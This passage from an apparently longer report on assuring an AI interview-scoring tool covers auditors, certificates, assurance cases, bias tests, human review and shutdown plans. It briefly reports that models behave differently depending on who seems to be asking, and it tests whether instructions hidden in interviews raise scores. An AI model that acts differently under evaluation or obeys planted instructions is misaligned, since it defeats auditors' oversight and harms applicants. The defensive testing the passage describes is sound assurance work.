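Other proposals would have outside evaluators work in the developers' offices. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested this in September 2026. The evaluators would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he warns that auditors who share an office and go to staff drinks will find it harder to criticise people they have befriended. Anthropic could also remove sensitive material from the published findings, though it could not remove a finding just because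 it was unfavourable.

According to the same article, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that models behave differently depending on who appears to be asking. The average effect was small, but it is another reason to send test interviews to the scorer through the employer's ordinary account.

The lack of agreed standards matters most when a claim is broad. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and broaden expertise, but that tests that measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build. This difficulty is a serious objection to certifying a model as "safe", but a weaker one to certifying a claim about pass rates, which has a formula and a natural source of data. A formula alone is not enough, however. The Center's *Getting Third-Party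 AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's law on hiring tools as a rule too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

### Certificates that claim too much

When Fieldguide announced its certificate, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". No set of 50 controls can show that an agent is safe for every customer, because one that is safe in an accounting firm may be dangerous in a hospital. Schellman, an AIUC partner and the first firm accredited to audit against the standard, described it more carefully as technical testing of a product's guardrails that complements the risk management in ISO 42001. Schellman sells both services, but its description gives customers a much better idea of what the auditor did.

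A certificate can be valuable even if it covers only one risk. An employer that knows an auditor has tested the scorer against prompt injection can spend its own money on testing accuracy and bias. The employer can make that choice only if the certificate states the version, the dates, the tests and what the auditor left out.

Certificates also do little to shift legal responsibility. Under the EU AI Act, a system provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the rules those standards cover. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of them, so certification under it brings no such presumption. In the United States, a careful audit may help an employer defend against a claim, especially in California, but a vendor's certificate does not excuse an employer whose tool unlawfully screens out older applicants.

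## What does a workable assurance design look like?

The employer has to combine several kinds of evidence about the interview scorer and explain how that evidence justifies using it, because no single certificate covers everything the employer needs to know. Engineers who work on railways, aircraft and other safety-critical systems use a format for this called an assurance case.

### The assurance case

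An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions. The main claim is usually too broad to test, so the writer divides it into smaller claims until a test result or document can support each one. Many writers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols, so a reader can follow each branch from the main claim to the evidence.

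For the interview scorer, the main claim might be that the tool is fit to help recruiters shortlist applicants for sales jobs. A smaller claim would be that women's pass rate is at least 80% of men's. The evidence is a set of last year's interviews, scored by the current version. The argument is that this year's applicants resemble last year's, so their pass rates should be similar. The claim also depends on the assumption that the model in use is the one the auditor tested.

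This format suits a system with a part that nobody on site can inspect. The auditor can list the unexamined part as an assumption, and a reader can see which claims depend on it. The comparison of pass rates requires the model to stay the same, but doesn't require knowing its training data. A claim that the model provider never trains on candidates' answers depends almost entirely on the provider's word. If that claim were false, the employer would have a privacy problem, but its evidence on pass rates would still be valid.

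An assurance case can be tidily argued and still be wrong. The person who writes it usually wants it to succeed, so someone else should look for ways each claim could be false.

### Two frameworks to build on

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University began their framework for third-party assurance with five requirements. The process should examine both how people built a system and what it produces, and cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved. It should also give clear instructions, recommend concrete improvements, and come with evidence that it works in practice.

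Their prototype has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each role, a grading rubric and a report template. The rubric grades process and outcomes separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system then receives one of four grades. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to evaluate the system. The others mean the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them, or follows best practice.

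The researchers tried the framework on two tools. One tagged business documents at a large private company, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first tool and seven about the second. The company's leaders had pushed for the document tool because they wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. One of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also reviewed the framework, and most considered it comprehensive and usable.

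These results suggest that interviews can reveal problems that no test of outputs would find, but they are much weaker evidence that assurance improves systems. The researchers applied their own framework, collected no data on how well either tool performed, and found the experts through personal and professional contacts. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells AI assurance.

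The framework also needs changes before it suits the interview scorer. One expert thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI. Three experts suggested changes for companies that use third-party models, such as adding a role for "integrators" or removing some stages. The software company would be the integrator here, and the assessor would have nobody to interview about how the model was trained. The framework should grade each claim separately. With a single overall grade, the assessor would have to either report inadequate access for the whole scorer, even though its pass rates are easy to test, or award a better grade that hides the missing evidence.

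NIST, the US government's standards institute, deals with third-party components more directly in its generative AI profile, a list of suggested actions published in July 2024. The profile points out that when a system has many outside components, it can be hard to tell which one caused a fault. Its suggestions for organisations that use them include:

- contract terms that allow the customer to evaluate the supplier's processes, and that require notice of serious incidents
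- a review of the supplier's system cards and model cards
- a new risk assessment after fine-tuning, after adding document retrieval, or when the original tests did not cover the intended use
- continuous monitoring, and regular rehearsals of what to do if the supplier's system fails
- a fallback, which may be manual work

The profile is better than the Carnegie Mellon framework at preparing a customer for a supplier's failure, but it gives less help with judging the evidence. It tells organisations to set minimum thresholds for approval but doesn't specify them, and it has no equivalent of the grading rubric. Both documents are voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page notes that the broader framework behind the profile is being revised.

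The design below takes most of its steps from published work:

| Step | Source |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the use and the people affected | NIST; Kim and colleagues |
| 2. Write testable claims with thresholds | The international vocabulary standard's definition of a claim; NIST; IMDA |
| 3. Assign each claim to provider evidence, the employer's own tests or live monitoring | Synthesis, drawing on accountants' carve-out reports |
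| 4. Test outputs, then components | IMDA |
| 5. Record what nobody could examine | NIST; Kim and colleagues |
| 6. State a conclusion with its version, period and conditions | Synthesis, drawing on the vocabulary standard and accountants' reports |
| 7. Arrange monitoring, complaints and shutdown | NIST |

The combination is also a synthesis, and nobody has tested it as a package.

### From the intended use to testable claims

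Suppose a retailer wants to use the interview scorer from January to June 2027 to shortlist applicants for sales jobs. It expects 5,000 applicants, a tenth of whom will answer in Spanish. An applicant passes with a score of 4 or 5, and recruiters then decide whom to call.

The retailer first writes down this use, along with the uses it forbids, such as ranking existing staff for redundancy. It lists the people affected, including candidates with disabilities and those who answer in Spanish, and asks recruiters whether they want the tool. It also decides at this stage whether the tool is worth having. Kim and colleagues recommend starting assurance this early, when problems are cheapest to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there.

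Next, the retailer turns its concerns into claims and sets a threshold for each before seeing any results. It then decides what evidence each claim needs. If a problem would show up in the scores or the written reasons, the retailer can test for it. If a claim depends on the model provider's practices, such as how it stores data, the retailer needs the provider's documents. Anything that could change after launch needs live monitoring. Some claims need more than one kind of evidence. For example, a test can show that pass rates were similar last year, but only monitoring can show whether they remain similar.

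The auditor then runs the output tests, followed by component tests wherever a result is bad or hard to explain. The completed table might look like this, with invented figures and 95% intervals in brackets:

| Claim | Evidence | Result | Gap | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women pass at no less than 80% of the men's rate | Own test: interviews of 1,500 men and 1,000 women from last year | Met: ratio of 0.93 (0.84 to 1.02) | Another 200 people did not report their sex | Recalculate every month |
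| Changing the signs of a candidate's sex moves the pass rate by no more than 2 points | Own test: 1,000 matched pairs | Met: 0.3 points in men's favour (0.6 in women's favour to 1.2 in men's) | Covers names, pronouns and only a few indirect clues | Repeat after any change to the prompt |
| No more than 5% of reasons contain an unsupported statement | Own test: two recruiters graded 600 reasons | Met: 2.5% (1.5% to 4.1%) | Did not measure omissions | Grade a new sample every quarter |
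| The scorer fails no more than 10% of good answers in either language | Own test: 300 English and 200 Spanish answers that two recruiters had passed | English met: 5% (3% to 8%). Spanish **not met**: 18% (13% to 24%) | The recruiters may share the same prejudices | Do not rely on scores for Spanish answers |
| Hidden instructions raise no more than 1% of scores | Own test: 300 interviews with a planted instruction | Met: no scores rose, so the upper limit is about 1% | Covers only known types of attack | Repeat after any change to the filters |
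| The model provider does not train on candidates' answers | Provider evidence: contract and type 2 security report | Accepted without testing | Nobody could inspect the provider's training | Get a new report every year |
| Every score comes from the tested model | Live monitoring: version records and a daily set of fixed answers | Open until launch | Small changes may go unnoticed | Stop scoring if the version changes |

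A full version would have similar claims about race, age and disability. The "gap" column follows NIST's recommendation that organisations document the risks they cannot measure and explain why they cannot. A gap can also affect how much weight a result deserves. If all 200 people who did not report their sex were women who failed, the impact ratio in the first row would be 0.77, below the threshold. This is very unlikely, but the retailer should know it is possible.

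### When a claim fails

The scorer wrongly fails almost one in five good Spanish answers. In a component test, the search nearly always found the right scoring guide, so the search is probably not the cause. But the guide is written only in English, and the model may also be weaker in Spanish. The retailer has four options.

The retailer could use the tool to score only English answers and have recruiters read the Spanish ones themselves. This would remove the known fault and, at ten minutes per interview, take recruiters about 83 hours for 500 interviews. But if recruiters are stricter than the scorer, or take weeks longer, candidates who answer in Spanish would still be worse off. Language is often related to national origin, so the retailer would need to compare pass rates and waiting times for English and Spanish answers.

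The retailer could keep scoring the Spanish answers and have a recruiter check every answer that the tool fails. To cut the error rate from 18% to the 10% limit, recruiters would have to catch at least 44% of the mistakes (1 − 10 ÷ 18). If the true error rate were 24%, the top of the interval, they would have to catch 58%.

The software company could change the model or the prompt, or translate the scoring guide. This might solve the problem permanently, but the new version might do worse in English, and it would need a full retest if the model or scoring prompt had changed.

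Finally, the retailer could withdraw the tool. This would be the right choice if the fault affected most candidates, if nobody could identify who was affected, or if the tool also failed in English and no fix was available before hiring began.

### How well does human review work?

Adding a reviewer is often the easiest of these options, and many organisations treat it as a complete answer. The evidence suggests that reviewers miss many errors:

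| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and others (2025), as reported in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) | Physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors | They caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and a similar share of omissions |
| An experiment cited in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) | People used a biased hiring algorithm | About 60% did not recognise the bias, even when prompted to look for it |
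| Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI* | 528 people chose job candidates, some with advice from a simulated AI | People largely followed biased advice |

The third study is the closest to the interview scorer. According to HR Dive, people who received neutral AI advice or none chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. Those who received moderately biased advice matched its bias, and those who received severely biased advice were only slightly less biased than the AI. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that people chose the candidates the AI favoured up to 90% of the time. The advice came from a simulation built to be biased, so the study shows how people respond to a biased tool but doesn't measure how often real tools are biased.

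A better tool can even make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes earlier research on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a higher-quality one they performed worse than inexperienced recruiters.

If the retailer's recruiters caught errors at the same rate as the physicians, the process would wrongly fail 12% to 13.5% of good Spanish answers, down from 18% but still above the limit. But checking interview scores is a different task from checking medical messages, so the retailer should measure how often its own recruiters catch errors.

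One way to measure how many wrong scores the recruiters catch is to mix 100 answers with scores known to be wrong into their normal work, and correct those scores before anyone makes a decision about a candidate. If the recruiters catch 60, the estimated error rate would fall to about 7%, which looks acceptable. But the interval for the catch rate runs from about 50% to 69%. In the worst case, with a true error rate of 24% and a catch rate of 50%, the process would still fail 12% of good answers. The retailer would need a larger test to be confident of meeting the limit.

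The test also needs some correct scores, because reviewers can introduce mistakes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to get worse results from the people they hired. So a high rate of overruling the tool doesn't prove that the review works. The same paper recommends comparing people working alone, people who see only the AI's prediction, and people who also see a reason linked to evidence. It suggests measuring decision time, correction rate, error severity, and whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups than for others.

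Overseers' working conditions also matter. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Overseers need to have the right information, notice the relevant signs and interpret them correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and a practical way to do so. A recruiter who sees only a score and a short reason, without the candidate's answer, lacks the right information. Even with the full answer, a recruiter with a target of 60 reviews an hour has too little time to use it.

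Even a good reviewer who sees one candidate at a time is unlikely to notice that women are passing less often than men, so someone else has to compare pass rates across all candidates. Responsibilities also need to be clear. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other.

Recruiters are less likely to follow a wrong score if they read the answer and record their own score first. But if they do this for every Spanish answer, the tool saves them little time. The retailer therefore decides to narrow the use to English and have recruiters read the Spanish interviews without a score. After recalculating the other results without the Spanish interviews and finding that they still meet the thresholds, the auditor can write a conclusion:

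> Version 4.2 of the interview scorer, using the model snapshot tested in November 2026, is suitable for helping recruiters at this retailer shortlist sales applicants who answer in English. Tests support the claims about pass rates, written reasons, good answers and hidden instructions. The claim that the model provider does not train on candidates' answers is based on the provider's contract and security report, which the auditor did not test. This conclusion applies from 1 January to 30 June 2027, but lapses if the model, scoring prompt or pass mark changes without a retest.

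This claim is much narrower than "the tool is fair and accurate", but a recruiter can learn from it when to use the scorer and when to stop.

### Monitoring, complaints and shutdown

The retailer needs to decide in advance what would make it investigate and what would make it stop using the tool. For the impact ratio, these thresholds should be different. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply in a month and 40 of the men pass. The number of women who pass would have to fall to 20 before the 95% interval was entirely below 0.80. Waiting for that much certainty could harm many women. But a ratio just below 0.80 could easily be due to chance, so stopping every time would make the tool unusable. A sensible rule is to investigate whenever the ratio falls below 0.80, and to stop if the investigation finds a fault or the whole interval is below 0.80. Recruiters would read all the failed answers during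 the investigation.

Some events should stop the scorer immediately, such as an unexpected change of model or one candidate seeing another's answers. NIST recommends setting criteria for deactivation and reviewing them regularly. The retailer should name a person who can switch the scorer off without waiting for a meeting, and a deputy for when that person is away.

Shutting down the system is realistic only if recruiters can take over. With 200 applicants a week, reading every interview would take about 33 hours, so the retailer needs to know who would do it. Rehearsing the handover once in each hiring round would show whether it works. After a shutdown, the retailer also has to find and reconsider the candidates whom the faulty version failed, which requires a record of which version produced each score.

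The retailer should offer candidates notice, an explanation and human review of a rejection even where the law does not require them. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) measured how much applicants value such features by having them choose between hypothetical hiring systems. Human involvement made them about 29 percentage points more likely to choose a system with a 10% error rate, and 24 points more likely to choose one with a 30% error rate. Explanations, an opt-out and a bias audit kept their value as errors increased. These results show that applicants want such features but do not establish that the features make decisions more accurate.

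Complaints will reveal only some of the tool's mistakes, so each month the retailer should also have two recruiters grade 50 randomly chosen rejected answers without seeing the tool's scores. If the recruiters find a serious problem, the retailer can correct it before the hiring round ends.

### What can a small employer afford?

The strongest practical objection to this design is the time it takes. To find 500 good answers in the two languages, recruiters might have to grade about 1,200. If two recruiters each grade every answer, at five minutes per answer, that claim alone would take 200 hours of work, at least twice as long as many of the complete tests in Singapore's pilot. A shop that hires ten people a year would be better off reading the interviews than testing the application this way.

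Employers that use the same scorer could share most of this work. If 20 of them split the 200 hours, each would contribute 10. The software company could run the shared tests, with an auditor chosen by the employers to check them. Each employer would test only what is specific to it, such as its scoring guide, cut-off and applicants. The smallest employers would have too few applicants to calculate a useful impact ratio, so they would have to rely on pooled results, which can hide a problem at one company. A recruiter could give them some protection by reading every answer before looking at the score.

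Public test sets can also help, but mostly with risks that are similar across applications. IMDA has listed recommended benchmarks for general facts, harmful content and adversarial prompts, and is adding them to Moonshot, a free testing toolkit. It offers none for biased decisions or data leaks, because these depend too heavily on the application. In the US, Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST will grade models on exclusive data as part of a shared government testing project. Like other benchmark scores, these grades could help the software company choose a model but could not replace tests of the scorer.

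Some of the interviews can also be made cheaper. Participants in the Carnegie Mellon study suggested replacing some with emails and asking people fewer questions about stages they know little about. However, one expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance, because internal teams already know the business and the system. A company that sees no benefit in an outside opinion will not agree to assurance just because it is cheaper, but it might if a customer refused to buy without it.

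### Documents that replace testing

Another objection is that companies will produce impressive documents and do little testing. Kim and colleagues share this concern, which they call "performative compliance". Language models make it more pressing because they can write an assurance case in seconds. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025) reports errors in 587 of 950 assurance case files generated by open models. Some had a main claim but no smaller claims, and others had no evidence. Newer models should make fewer of these structural mistakes, but that may make the problem worse, because a complete and well-written case with invented or irrelevant evidence is harder to spot than a broken one.

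*LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes giving a language model formal rules for finding problems in an assurance case and suggesting repairs. The model could catch a claim with no evidence attached, but it cannot confirm that anyone ran a reported test. The auditor still needs to open the underlying records, rerun a sample of the tests and check that the results match. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers study whether publishing assurance reports regularly would make companies more accountable. Regular publication would let outsiders notice when a company's model changes but its report does not.

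A related criticism is that no audit can find every risk, partly because people disagree about what counts as fair. Mökander and colleagues accept this, but argue that audits can still make hidden choices visible. The table for the interview scorer does this in a modest way, by showing the limit the retailer chose to candidates who might think that failing 10% of good answers is far too many.

### Lighter treatment for low-risk uses

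Most applications do not need all of this. NIST recommends that evaluations be proportional to the risk, and IMDA rejects a universal pass mark. The retailer could decide how much to do by asking how serious a mistake would be, how many people it would affect, and whether they would notice it in time to correct it.

| | Drafts job adverts for staff to edit | Answers applicants' questions about vacancies | Scores interviews |
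|---|---|---|---|
| Likely harm | A misleading or off-putting advert | An applicant misses a deadline | A good candidate loses a job and never learns why |
| Tests before launch | 30 to 50 typical requests | A few hundred questions, including some it should decline, plus red teaming | Every claim in the full table |
| Examiner | The team that uses it | Someone outside the team | An independent auditor |
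| Checks after launch | Occasional samples | Monthly samples and complaints | Daily and monthly checks, with a shutdown plan |

The advert tool belongs in the first column only if staff actually edit the drafts. If they publish nearly all of them unchanged, the retailer should test the tool more thoroughly.

People can also start using a low-risk tool for something riskier. A recruiter might paste CVs into the advert tool and ask which applicant fits best, and the light tests would be no use for assessing that decision. Keeping a short list of forbidden uses and occasionally checking the logs would take very little effort and could catch this early.
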